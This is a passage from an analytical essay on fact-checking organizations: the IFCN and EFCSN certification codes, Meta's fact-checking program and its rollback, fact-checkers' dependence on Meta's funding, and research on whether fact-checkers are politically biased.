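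Because of the rating, Facebook showed the article to fewer people and warned those who shared it. The company estimated that a false rating cut an article's later views by about 80%. ThinkProgress called this censorship by a political opponent. Millhiser argued that a person can "say" something by implying it, and that Kavanaugh's meaning was clear to anyone who knew the law. The magazine's defenders answered that a headline reporting what someone said should be accurate, and that many people on Facebook read only the headline. Under Facebook's rules, ThinkProgress had to appeal to *The Weekly Standard*, which had issued the rating.

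*The Weekly Standard* had the better argument about the headline, which attributed to Kavanaugh a promise he had not made. His vote to overturn *Roe* in 2022 shows that Millhiser predicted well, but it does not change what Kavanaugh had said in 2018. The penalty is harder to defend, because it hid a reasonable legal argument along with a bad headline. The code could not have settled this, because it has no rule about whether a false headline makes a whole article false and does not govern what a platform does with a verdict.

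The 2020 revision would have affected *The Weekly Standard*'s admission, though. The United States had more than five signatories, so a new team there would have needed a year of published work before applying. The magazine closed in December 2018, before the rule existed.

### The European code

European fact-checkers wrote their own code in 2022, with funding from the European Commission. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2022) announced that 44 of the 45 voting organizations had approved it. The network now has more than 60 members, some of which belong to both systems. The two codes have much the same aims, but the European one is stricter in several ways.

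| | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | One | Two, each unaware of who the other is |
| Decision | Majority of voting board members | Two-thirds of the voting members of an elected Governance Body |
| Minimum output | About one fact-check a week for 6 or 12 months | Four a month for a year |
| Funders to disclose publicly | Those above 5% of revenue | Those above 5%, plus all online platforms and public funders |
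| Renewal | Every two years after five successful renewals | Every two years |

The EFCSN's *Code of Standards* also requires members to disclose smaller sources of income to the assessors in confidence, and to have someone other than the author edit each fact-check. Before the vote, the Governance Body must ask members from the applicant's country for their opinions. They are the most likely to know about a hidden connection to a political party, but they may also be the applicant's competitors, so their opinions are not binding. The EFCSN pays each assessor €350, so a European application gets about twice as much paid scrutiny.

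The Serbian fact-checker Istinomer applied in February 2023, and its published application gives an example of this scrutiny. In the EFCSN's *Verified Members* pages, the first assessor, Zarka Radoja, wrote that, judging by Istinomer's work, it was "obvious that donors don't have influence" on its editorial policy. She also wrote that its choice of subjects reflected political reality, because most decisions in Serbia are in the hands of one person and his party. In May, the second assessor, Radomir Kračković, also rated Istinomer compliant.

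Radoja's point about Serbian politics required local knowledge and is the kind of judgment a quota would rule out. Her finding about donors is weaker, because an assessor reading published articles can detect a slant but not a decision to leave an article unwritten because a donor would have disliked it. The European code openly states a similar limit, that neither the assessors nor the Governance Body has the power to verify members' transparency statements. The network therefore relies on the threat of a sanction procedure if someone later proves a statement false.

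### What a code can and cannot secure

Codes like these work best on what an assessor can see on a website. An assessor can check whether the site lists its funders and whether the sources linked in a fact-check support it. Before 2016, a fact-checker could keep its donors secret and remain in good standing with its peers, but a signatory now needs a waiver to keep them secret.

A corrections policy is only useful if fact-checkers follow it. Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, examined the websites of all 62 EFCSN members. All but one had a corrections policy, but 19 of the 62 published no corrections between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, and the typical member corrected fewer than 1% of its fact-checks. In a random sample of 299 corrections, only 56 changed a verdict or the method behind it. Most of the others were minor updates or fixes to spelling and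 style.

The study measured published corrections and could not count errors, so it does not show that many members hide their mistakes. A small organization producing the minimum of four fact-checks a month would have published fewer than 90 in that period, and at the typical rate it might well have had nothing to correct. The researchers also found that 37.5% of the sampled corrections did not explain the cause of the error, but the European code requires an explanation only for substantial mistakes. Eighteen members more clearly broke the code by not telling readers how to complain to the EFCSN, which an assessor could check in a few minutes. Brautović and colleagues relied on machine translation for many of the sites, so they may have missed one or two of these notices, but they probably did not miss all 18.

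No code guarantees that fact-checkers choose claims fairly. Suppose a fact-checker publishes 30 articles about one party and 10 about another. The fact-checker might be biased, or the first party might be making more false claims that matter. An assessor who reads all 40 articles cannot tell which, because the articles do not include the claims that editors considered and rejected. Neither network requires members to keep a log of rejected claims for assessors to sample, though either could.

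Disclosure doesn't guarantee public trust either. Faktoje, an Albanian fact-checker, became an IFCN signatory in 2020 and also belongs to the European network, the EFCSN. In October 2026, several Albanian media outlets used the financial statements on Faktoje's website to question its independence. Faktoje believes they were retaliating for its work with Meta, in which it had debunked false stories about protesters. In *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026), the EFCSN calls the articles a coordinated campaign and reports similar attacks across Europe. The EFCSN is defending a member, so it is not neutral. Still, hostile outlets can use a donor list to attack a fact-checker, and readers who already dislike a donor will not be reassured by seeing its name.

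Certification also cannot provide a stable income. It made fact-checkers eligible for Facebook's money but did not oblige Facebook to keep paying, and the American partners were still certified when Meta decided to drop them.

### A certifier with the same funders

Critics can fairly object that the IFCN takes money from some of the same organizations that pay the fact-checkers it certifies. The *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement* lists Meta, Google, the US State Department and the Open Society Foundations among its funders since 2015. The IFCN also passes money on through its Global Fact Check Fund, which has awarded nearly $6 million to 134 organizations since 2023. In the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% of the signatories that answered the question had received IFCN support that year. The European network, the EFCSN, has also received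 grants from Google and Meta, and it represents its members in negotiations with platforms, including over pay.

This could weaken certification in at least two ways. Meta needed fact-checkers in many countries, so it may have preferred a certifier that admitted plenty of them, and a certifier that depended on Meta might have obliged. The IFCN might also hesitate to expel an organization it had just given a grant, since the grant would then look like a mistake. There is no direct evidence that either happened. The rejections show that the process is more than a formality, but a year with no official investigations could mean either that signatories behaved well or that the IFCN was lenient.

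Replacing Meta and Google as the IFCN's funders would solve only part of the problem, because fact-checkers would still vote on other fact-checkers' applications. Giving the independent members a vote would help with that, provided that Poynter's president stayed out of decisions about PolitiFact. The IFCN publishes its assessments, so a researcher could also check how lenient it has been. The researcher could ask people with no ties to the field to score a sample of old applications on the same 31 criteria, without telling them the results, and count how many they would have turned down.

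## What did money from social media platforms change?

Certification made a fact-checker eligible for Meta's fact-checking program, and by 2024 about three in five of the organizations in the IFCN's annual survey had joined it. TikTok also paid fact-checkers through a similar program, and Google gave grants. But Meta was by far the biggest customer, and it could change the rules or leave.

### How Meta's program works

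Meta's software flags posts that may be misleading and sends them to fact-checkers, as GZERO Media's *Meta kills fact-checking operation* explains. The fact-checkers decide which ones to investigate. For *“When politicians make claims, we are journalists”*, Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau (2026) interviewed 20 fact-checkers in ten EU countries. One said that Meta's fact-checking partners can turn down its suggestions and look for posts themselves.

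After investigating, the fact-checker writes an article and gives the post one of Meta's ratings. If someone used AI to make a video of a flood that never happened and posted it as news, the fact-checker would rate it Altered, and Meta would label the video and show it to far fewer people. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, a False rating has the same effect, while a Partly False rating reduces a post's reach less. Posts rated Missing Context usually get a label but keep their reach. Anyone who tries to share a rated post sees a pop-up with the fact-checker's article, and people who have already shared it get a notification.

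Meta also applies the rating to near-identical copies, which lets a few fact-checkers affect a huge number of posts. In the first half of 2025, about 25 million items in the EU carried a label, according to the EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026). People who started to share a labeled item gave up between 53% and 66% of the time, depending on the country, though some might have given up without the label. A post that makes the same false claim in different words usually gets no label, because Meta worries that a small change in wording could make the claim true.

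Better evidence that ratings matter comes from inside Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency that is now the world's largest fact-checking organization. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cage, Gallo and colleagues followed the stories that AFP's fact-checkers proposed at daily meetings over 18 months. One of the researchers worked there as a fact-checker and collected data on 944 hoaxes. The team compared hoaxes AFP checked with similar ones it dropped, often for lack of time or firm evidence. The checked hoaxes spread less, partly because people became more likely to delete their own posts. This comparison is less reliable than an experiment because hoaxes that AFP could not refute may differ from those it could.

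Meta's policy is not to remove a post just because a fact-checker has rated it. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, examined 2,053 debunking articles by 16 of Meta's partners in Europe and Latin America and found that about 30% of the false posts had disappeared. She could not tell whether Facebook or the users had deleted them, but the AFP study suggests that users deleted at least some.

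People who keep sharing false posts can face penalties on their whole account, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. These penalties are often short. *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers*, a report on 290 Facebook pages that fact-checkers had each rated at least ten times, found that 84% of the accounts that lost the right to earn money on Facebook later got it back, some in two days.

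Meta pays its partners under individual contracts. Because of the IFCN's disclosure rules, readers can often learn that Meta pays a fact-checker, but they usually can't learn the terms. Some fact-checkers in Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau's study would not discuss their arrangements because they had signed nondisclosure agreements. In Poland, Meta would not tell XYZ how long its agreements with fact-checkers last (*Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*).

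Meta's partners may not rate opinions or politicians' speech. Meta counts candidates, officeholders, many senior appointees, parties and party leaders as politicians, and says it exempts them because it believes in free expression and respects the democratic process. One fact-checker complained to Gonzalez and colleagues that in their country anyone could escape ratings by running for a county council. After fact-checkers there objected, Meta let them rate some minor candidates, such as those who had never held office, at least until an election was called.

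QUT's *Meta is abandoning fact checking* points out that fact-checkers can still publish checks of politicians on their own websites, but that this does not affect the original post. If Elizabeth Warren had posted her 267% claim on Facebook while PolitiFact was a partner, PolitiFact could have published its verdict but not attached it to her post. Meta chose to exempt politicians and had no technical reason to do so. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that the user-written notes that replaced the American program did appear on politicians' posts during the 2026 midterms.

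A publisher that disagrees with a rating must appeal to the fact-checker that gave it, as ThinkProgress had to do in 2018. In its *Third-party fact-checking publisher FAQs*, Meta asks fact-checkers to acknowledge an appeal within one business day, and tells publishers they may have to contact several fact-checkers if more than one rated the post. Sending appeals to the fact-checkers keeps Meta out of arguments about particular verdicts, at least formally, but it also means that no independent person hears the appeal.

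### The end of the American program

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections. He accused the fact-checkers of political bias. Jesse Stiller, the managing editor of Check Your Fact, said his site learned of the decision from the video. He told Fox News that at this rate the site would be "done in a few months" (*Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg's pivot*).

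Neil Brown, the president of Poynter, told PolitiFact that Meta had set the program's tools and rules and "always held the cards." Brown had an interest in saying so, since PolitiFact was losing a contract, but the program's design supports his claim. Fact-checkers chose the verdicts, while Meta decided which posts were eligible, what the ratings meant, and what happened to a post afterwards.

Meta closed its American program in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had announced the date three days earlier, El Venezolano Houston reported in *El programa de verificación de Meta dejará de funcionar en EEUU*. At the time, the IFCN expected Meta to phase out the program everywhere by 2026. That has not happened, but the program's future is uncertain almost everywhere. In January 2026, Indicator reported in *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*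 that Meta had renewed many of its contracts outside the United States until the end of 2026, often for much less money.

Meta's fact-checking program has covered every EU country except Malta. Meta has signed the fact-checking commitments in the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which regulators can use to judge whether a platform is doing enough about the risks it creates. Google and YouTube withdrew from those commitments in 2025. Meta has stayed, but it told the EU that it was still evaluating whether the practices apply to its products (Meta, 2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions about content, asked whether Meta's list of countries with fact-checking would stay accurate as Community Notes expanded. Meta gave a similarly vague answer, recorded in the board's *Community Notes*, that the list was "subject to change periodically."

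Meta may replace fact-checkers in Latin America next. On September 9, 2026, it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step toward doing so. During the test, the public cannot see the notes and fact-checking continues. Meta gave no date for the change, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement. When Engadget asked about such criticism for *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), a spokesperson said only that there were no changes "at this time."

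Meta left Brazil, its largest market in the region, out of the test. In *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina* (Reta, 2026), Ivan Paganotti, a journalism professor at the University of São Paulo, said that Brazil's stricter regulation might lead Meta to decide differently there. The same explanation fits Europe. But Meta has also kept paying fact-checkers in many countries without comparable laws, so regulation cannot be the only reason.

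### How much did fact-checkers depend on Meta?

The best figures come from the International Fact-Checking Network's (IFCN) surveys of its signatories. In February 2026, 141 organizations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of signatories, answered questions about 2025. The survey did not cover organizations that had already closed or uncertified fact-checkers. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) gives comparable figures for 2024.

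| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations in Meta's program | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Average share of revenue from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share of revenue from TikTok's program | 11.9% | 5.1% |

In 2025, 56.9% of organizations got at least half of their income from a single source, and 76% called themselves vulnerable or in crisis. These figures overlap because the IFCN gave dependence on a single funder as an example of vulnerability.

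The average revenue shares are less reliable than they look. The IFCN told respondents to make their percentages add up to 100, so the averages should also add up to 100 if they cover the same organizations. The published averages add up to about 128% for 2025 and about 172% for 2024. The IFCN may have averaged each source only over the organizations that entered a number for it. Either way, 34.3% cannot be Meta's share of one pooled total, and the fall from 45.5% might partly reflect a change in how many organizations left blanks.

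Another question allows a better estimate. The IFCN asked organizations in the program to pick the range that contained Meta's share of their revenue. Of the 85 that answered, 10 were not sure. The published percentages imply these numbers for the other 75:

| Meta's share of revenue | Organizations | Midpoint | Organizations × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9% | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 10–25% | 15 | 17.5 | 262.5 |
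| 26–50% | 25 | 38 | 950 |
| 51–75% | 14 | 63 | 882 |
| 76–100% | 18 | 88 | 1,584 |
| Total | 75 | | 3,693.5 |

The average participant got 49.2% of its revenue from Meta (3,693.5 ÷ 75). Only 56.2% of respondents took part in the program, and the rest got nothing from it, so the average across all respondents was about 28% (49.2% × 0.562).

This estimate is rough. The average participant would get 38% of its revenue from Meta if every organization were at the bottom of its range, and 60% if every one were at the top. Also, 85 organizations gave answers about Meta's share, but only 77 (56.2% of the 137 that answered most of the questions) were participants. Perhaps some of the extra eight had left the program during the year. Counting all 85 as participants would raise the overall average to about 31%.

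The same method gives about 51% for participants and 31% for all respondents in the 2024 survey. So the average share probably fell by much less than the 11 points in the headline figures, and it may not have fallen at all. Fact-checkers may still have lost a lot of money. Total revenue fell at 45.3% of the organizations in 2025, and Meta's share of an organization's budget can stay the same while Meta's payments and the budget both shrink.

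### Did the money change verdicts?

There is little evidence that Meta influenced verdicts. In an interview with Gonzalez and colleagues, one fact-checker said their organization might sometimes have rated people who were arguably politicians, but that Meta had never asked it to take anything down. The EFCSN also reports that the program respects its partners' editorial independence. But the fact-checker's organization takes Meta's money, and the EFCSN represents organizations that do. Gonzalez and colleagues found some of their interviewees through personal connections, and the nondisclosure agreements may have kept others from describing problems.

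Another reason to doubt that Meta bought verdicts is that it usually has no stake in whether a particular vaccine hoax is rated False or Partly False. It does have a stake in claims about Meta itself, such as claims about how it handles users' data. A good test would compare how partners and nonpartners rate those claims. The interviews cannot replace this test, because a fact-checker might go easy on a funder without noticing.

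Meta did influence the form of verdicts. Its document *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines the categories for Facebook, which don't include PolitiFact's Half True, for example. In a close call, a fact-checker who knows that False sharply cuts a post's reach, and that Missing Context usually doesn't, might also hesitate to choose False. That might be good if it made fact-checkers more careful, but it would mean that the verdict depended on more than the evidence.

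### From politicians to viral posts

The money probably had more influence on what fact-checkers chose to check. Meta pays them to rate posts on its platforms but excludes politicians' speech, so they have a financial reason to spend their time debunking viral hoaxes rather than checking senators.

Graves, Valérie Bélair-Gagnon and Rebekah Larsen call the field's move from political claims to viral rumors the "debunking turn." In an interview with Poynter (2023), Graves cited a master's thesis by Thomas van Damme, who analyzed five years of fact-checks from around the world. Debunking began to rise sharply in 2017 and 2018 and made up about two-thirds of fact-checks in 2020. Graves also did a quick count of PolitiFact's latest 100 fact-checks and found that only about 21 were about public figures, although Adair had founded the site to rate politicians.

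Meta's money was probably an important cause of fact-checkers' shift toward debunking, but not the only one. The timing fits, because Meta's program began in December 2016. However, 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, when fact-checkers would have had plenty of health rumors to debunk even if nobody had paid them. One organization told Gonzalez and colleagues that it had started covering social media rumors because of the war in Ukraine. Van Damme's data also contained too many of Meta's partners to be representative. Debunking a hoax is quicker than checking a politician's claim, so it takes up less of fact-checkers' time than its share of the articles suggests.

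Fact-checkers liked debunking hoaxes for more than the money. They told Graves it was rewarding to know that fewer people would see a hoax because they had debunked it. Checking a politician rarely has such an immediate effect.

It is less clear whether fact-checkers now do less political fact-checking. Suppose an organization publishes ten checks of politicians a month, then uses Meta's money to hire two people who publish forty debunks a month. Politicians now make up only a fifth of its articles, but it checks them as often as before. Graves thinks Meta's money has certainly helped to pay for other work, including checks of public figures, though some organizations have given up political fact-checking. In a survey by Gonzalez and colleagues, more than 70% of the EU respondents in Meta's program said their organizations checked politicians often or very often. The survey had only 23 EU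 respondents in total, so this is only weak evidence.

Even if fact-checkers check politicians as much as they used to, Facebook's program has a selection effect, because the choice of which claims to rate distorts what users see. Every rating could be correct, and users would still see warnings on their neighbors' posts but not on their president's. One fact-checker complained to Gonzalez and colleagues that the program could penalize a person with a small audience but not a politician spreading disinformation.

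TikTok's program raises a different problem because some of the fact-checks it pays for are never published. One person asked Graves whether the work was still journalism "if it's B2B," meaning sold by one business to another. Readers don't benefit from such a check unless TikTok acts on it, and they can't judge whether it was right.

The shift toward debunking may be reversing. The share of organizations that checked mostly political claims rose from 9.3% in 2024 (11% according to the later survey report) to 19% in 2025, while the share that checked mostly online rumors fell from about 31% to 24%. This is what one would expect if platform money had encouraged debunking and that money had since declined. But it is only one year's change, and respondents may have trouble telling the categories apart. Holan, who now directs the IFCN, told Poynter (2025) that politicians often repeat viral claims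 and that people who spread rumors online borrow from politicians.

### Which fact-checkers survived?

Logically Facts, a fact-checker based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok, according to Ryan. The platforms could end its work without asking it to change a verdict. The Dispatch, a conservative American site, had promised to keep fact-checking without Meta's money, but by June 2026 it had published only one article in its fact-check section since October. Its editor, Steve Hayes, said that some fact-checks had appeared elsewhere on the site and that he hoped to restart the section soon.

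The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center got most of its revenue from Meta until Meta scaled back its contract. Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, said in a webinar that the center had stayed open by working with government bodies and private companies, including a project with the police against online scams. Francisco (2026) reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* that the center tried to protect its editorial independence while doing this work. Its independence may be harder to protect when working with the police than with Meta, because a fact-checker is more likely to have to contradict the police.

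When the IFCN surveyed fact-checkers a few weeks after Zuckerberg's announcement, 8% said they might have to shut down, and about 30% expected to publish less. In the United States, where the program ended, the number of active projects fell only from 65 to 61 during 2025. But Meta was still paying fact-checkers in other countries, so most of those who feared for their survival have not yet faced the full loss of its funding.

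The effect of Meta's cuts is also hard to separate from the effects of other funding cuts. The US government cut foreign aid that had supported journalism in many countries. Google stopped supporting the IFCN's Global Fact Check Fund, to which it and YouTube had committed about $13.2 million. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also lost its Google funding, after receiving more than £1 million the year before. Google's money came largely as grants, and it disappeared about as quickly as Meta's contracts did, which is worrying for fact-checkers because grants are now their largest source of income.

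Defenders of Meta's money argue that many of these organizations would never have existed without it, and the evidence mostly supports them. Graves told Poynter that Meta's partners had driven much of the growth in fact-checking, especially in Asia. AFP started its fact-checking unit only in 2017 and within six years was the world's biggest fact-checker. In the 2025 survey, 18 organizations still got more than three-quarters of their revenue from Meta, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for most of their work. A fact-checker that opened with Meta's money and closed when the money stopped still debunked hoaxes for several years.

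Glenn Kessler warned at the same webinar that relying on one source of money was risky for fact-checkers. An organization could have followed this advice by limiting Meta's share of its revenue to, say, a third. That would have been easier for an American site with wealthy readers than for a small newsroom in Mongolia, which would probably have had to turn down work that nobody else was offering to pay for.

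## Are fact-checkers biased, and what followed from the accusation?

When Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would drop its American fact-checkers, he said they had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. American conservatives had complained about this for more than a decade. They claim that fact-checkers choose unfairly what to check, that they rate one party more harshly, and that their staff favor the Democrats.

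The claim about staff is the easiest to believe. Most American fact-checkers come from journalism, and when Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit surveyed American journalists in 2022, about 36% called themselves Democrats, 3.4% Republicans, and most of the rest independents. PolitiFact can bar its journalists from giving money to candidates, but not from having preferences. Those preferences make the work unfair only if they affect which statements fact-checkers pick or how they rate them, and researchers have mostly studied those two questions.

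### Why a count of "false" ratings proves little

Critics of fact-checkers often start by counting ratings. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found that PolitiFact rated 297 of President Trump's statements in 2017 and 2018 and judged 209 of them, about 70%, Mostly False or worse. *TILT* (2020), an article on the center's own site, NewsBusters, treats this as a sign of bias. A defender of PolitiFact would answer that Trump said a lot of false things, and the count fits either explanation.

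Suppose a fact-checker gives 200 "false" ratings in a year, 120 (60%) to Party A and 80 to Party B. At least four situations could produce those totals. Each cell gives Party A's number, then Party B's.

| Situation | Share of all the party's claims that are false | Claims checked | Checked claims that are really false | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is less accurate | 60% / 40% | 200 / 200 | 120 / 80 | 120 / 80 |
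| Editors check A more often | 50% / 50% | 240 / 160 | 120 / 80 | 120 / 80 |
| Editors pick A's weaker claims and B's stronger ones | 50% / 50% | 200 / 200 | 120 / 80 | 120 / 80 |
| Editors rate A more harshly | 50% / 50% | 200 / 200 | 100 / 100 | 120 / 80 |

The fact-checker makes mistakes only in the bottom row, where it rates 20 of A's true claims false and lets 20 of B's false claims pass. The two middle rows show a selection effect. Every rating in them is correct, but a reader who compares the totals will wrongly conclude that A is less honest.

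Some of these situations are easy to tell apart. A researcher could count articles to find out whether editors check A more often, and could detect harsh ratings by asking other people to rate the same claims without knowing who made them. But a fair fact-checker covering a less accurate party would publish the same record as one who picks that party's weaker claims. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to know how often the unchecked claims are false, which can't be estimated from the published ratings because fact-checkers don't choose claims at random.

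### Do fact-checkers pick on Republicans?

The best evidence on how often fact-checkers check each party comes from Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*. They counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the many it never checked. Earlier studies often looked only at politicians who had been checked at least once, so they could not show whom fact-checkers ignored.

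About 20% of members of Congress received 90% of PolitiFact's checks on members, and Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined. After adjusting for leadership positions, news coverage, social media activity and several other factors, Greene and colleagues estimated that a Republican got 0.03 more checks a year than a Democrat. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.16, so the difference could easily be zero. Party leaders got about two more checks a year than other members.

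This is good evidence that PolitiFact did not check Republicans in Congress more often because of their party. But the study leaves out Trump, who matters a lot to this argument. Its averages imply about 820 checks of all members of Congress over four years, while the Media Research Center counted 297 checks of Trump in two years. A president is more prominent than any senator, so the same preference for famous people may explain how often Trump was checked.

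Equal numbers of checks also can't show whether editors pick one party's weaker claims. Greene and colleagues note that Adair, PolitiFact's founder, has said the organization aims to balance its checks across the parties. A newsroom with that aim will tend to check the parties in roughly equal numbers, however it chooses among a particular senator's statements.

Editors have a lot of freedom in choosing which statements to check. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared checks of Trump during his first presidency. The *Washington Post* had tried to record every false or misleading thing he said and had listed 30,573 statements. Even so, its list omitted 22.6% of the 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or lower. Other fact-checkers overlapped with PolitiFact much less. In a random sample of 100 of PolitiFact's checks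 of Trump, FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes 8. Editors with this much discretion could choose in a biased way, although nobody has shown that they do.

### Do they rate Republicans more harshly?

Some critics doubt that anyone can rate political statements fairly. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers give a single rating to a statement that contains several facts, and rate predictions before anyone can know whether they will come true. They argued that fact-checkers wrongly assume facts are unambiguous, and so mistake political disagreement for lying. PolitiFact faced this kind of ambiguity with President Obama's 2012 statement about job growth, when its editors had to decide whether to rate his figures or the credit he seemed to be taking.

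Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalized too much from anecdotes. In her own study, fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share the same political bias.

Uscinski is right that agreement doesn't prove accuracy. But when two fact-checkers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong, so it is still useful to know how often that happens.

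*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Both had rated only about one statement in ten. They generally agreed about obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less about statements in the Half True or Mostly False range.

An early version of Lim's abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in 2017, put the agreement at a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how much better two raters do than chance:

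kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means that the raters agree about 71% of the time. In the draft, Lim called this too low by social science standards. Poynter (2017) accepted part of the criticism in an article about the draft, noting that editors use their judgment to assign ratings and might gradually change their standards.

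Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, came to a much more favorable conclusion. They used software to match claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. Of 749 matches, 521 (69.6%) had identical ratings. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

| Reason | Matches |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more rating categories | 98 |
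| The two focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were not really the same | 57 |
| One checked before there was enough evidence | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction was about Ben Carson, a Republican politician who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought that was what he meant and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

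The figure of one contradiction in 749 depends on a generous definition of agreement. The 59 differences in focus include a rumor that Congress had given itself a 21% raise, which Snopes rated False and PolitiFact rated Mostly False. A politician who got the worse of two ratings would call that a disagreement. If we remove only the 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim, Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings 75% of the time (521 ÷ 692), which is not very different from Lim's result.

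How often fact-checkers agree also depends on the kind of claim. Candidates often choose words that are hard to pin down, whereas many of the rumors Snopes checks are made up. Fact-checkers also read one another's work. In 2021, Snopes could not establish whether the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim False in an article that cited Snopes. When one fact-checker has read the other's work, their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

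Markowitz and colleagues found a similar mixture. When the *Post* and PolitiFact had both rated a statement by Trump, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.45, but they rarely disagreed about whether it was basically true. They differed widely on Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave him four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers," while PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had once received an award after donating land. The difference came from how literally each fact-checker took the claim.

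Many critics think fact-checkers make such decisions unfairly. In *Checking the Fact Checkers*, Friedman complains that PunditFact, a PolitiFact project, changed "all" to "more likely" in a claim about the people who wanted to impeach Obama, then rated it Mostly True. He argues that it read a conservative commentator's words in the least favorable way. Friedman chose his own examples, so they can't show a general pattern, but they suggest a good experiment in which fact-checkers would rate the same ambiguous statement attributed to different parties.

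Friedman also mentions PolitiFact's September 2020 check of a guest on Tucker Carlson's show who said the Covid virus came from a laboratory. PolitiFact rated this Pants on Fire. It withdrew the rating in May 2021 because scientists were by then more divided than its sources had suggested. The mistake helped convince many conservatives that fact-checkers were biased. But the mistake could also have come from trusting a narrow group of experts, as PolitiFact did when it checked Glenn Beck's claim about the Muslim Brotherhood.

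### Do conservatives share more false information?

If one side shares more misinformation, a fair fact-checker will give it more bad ratings. This is hard to test because researchers usually rely on fact-checkers to say what counts as misinformation.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by asking ordinary people (*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, 2024). They sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had posted a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (MIT Sloan, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, 2024).

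The researchers then looked at which news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and a sample of 970 members of the public, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*. By the public's ratings, the median Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. Trump supporters still shared far more of these links by the Republicans' ratings alone. Similar patterns appeared in seven other datasets from 16 countries.

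This finding is hard to dismiss as liberal bias, since Republicans also distrusted the sites. But the study rated sites rather than individual claims, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. The users in the study were also unusually political, and many were posting just before an election that Trump would falsely claim to have won. The researchers warn that the pattern might differ at other times. They also don't know why Twitter suspended any particular account, so they can't rule out that Twitter was biased too.

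Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked instead at individual posts on X (formerly Twitter) and the Community Notes that users write about them. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

To do this, the algorithm models each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

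The model learns raters' viewpoints from how they vote. Suppose 80 liberals all rate a note helpful and 20 conservatives all rate it unhelpful. The note has 80% approval, but the model attributes the split to viewpoint and gives the note a middling helpfulness score. If 35 of 50 liberals and 35 of 50 conservatives rate another note helpful, it has only 70% approval but gets a higher score. X publishes a note when its score is high enough.

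Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 English-language notes on posts by people whose politics the researchers could estimate. About 60% of these notes were on Republicans' posts. Among the 19,569 notes that users on both sides found helpful, the share rose to 70%. One would expect it to fall if Democrats had merely been flooding Republicans with unfair notes. More posts in a random sample came from Democrats, so the gap doesn't reflect Republicans posting more.

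Renault and colleagues could not remove the selection effect entirely, because people still choose which posts to write notes on. Note-writers also often cite professional fact-checkers, so the two systems are not fully independent. Mosleh and Rand worked on both studies, and I would put more weight on the results if an unrelated group had repeated them.

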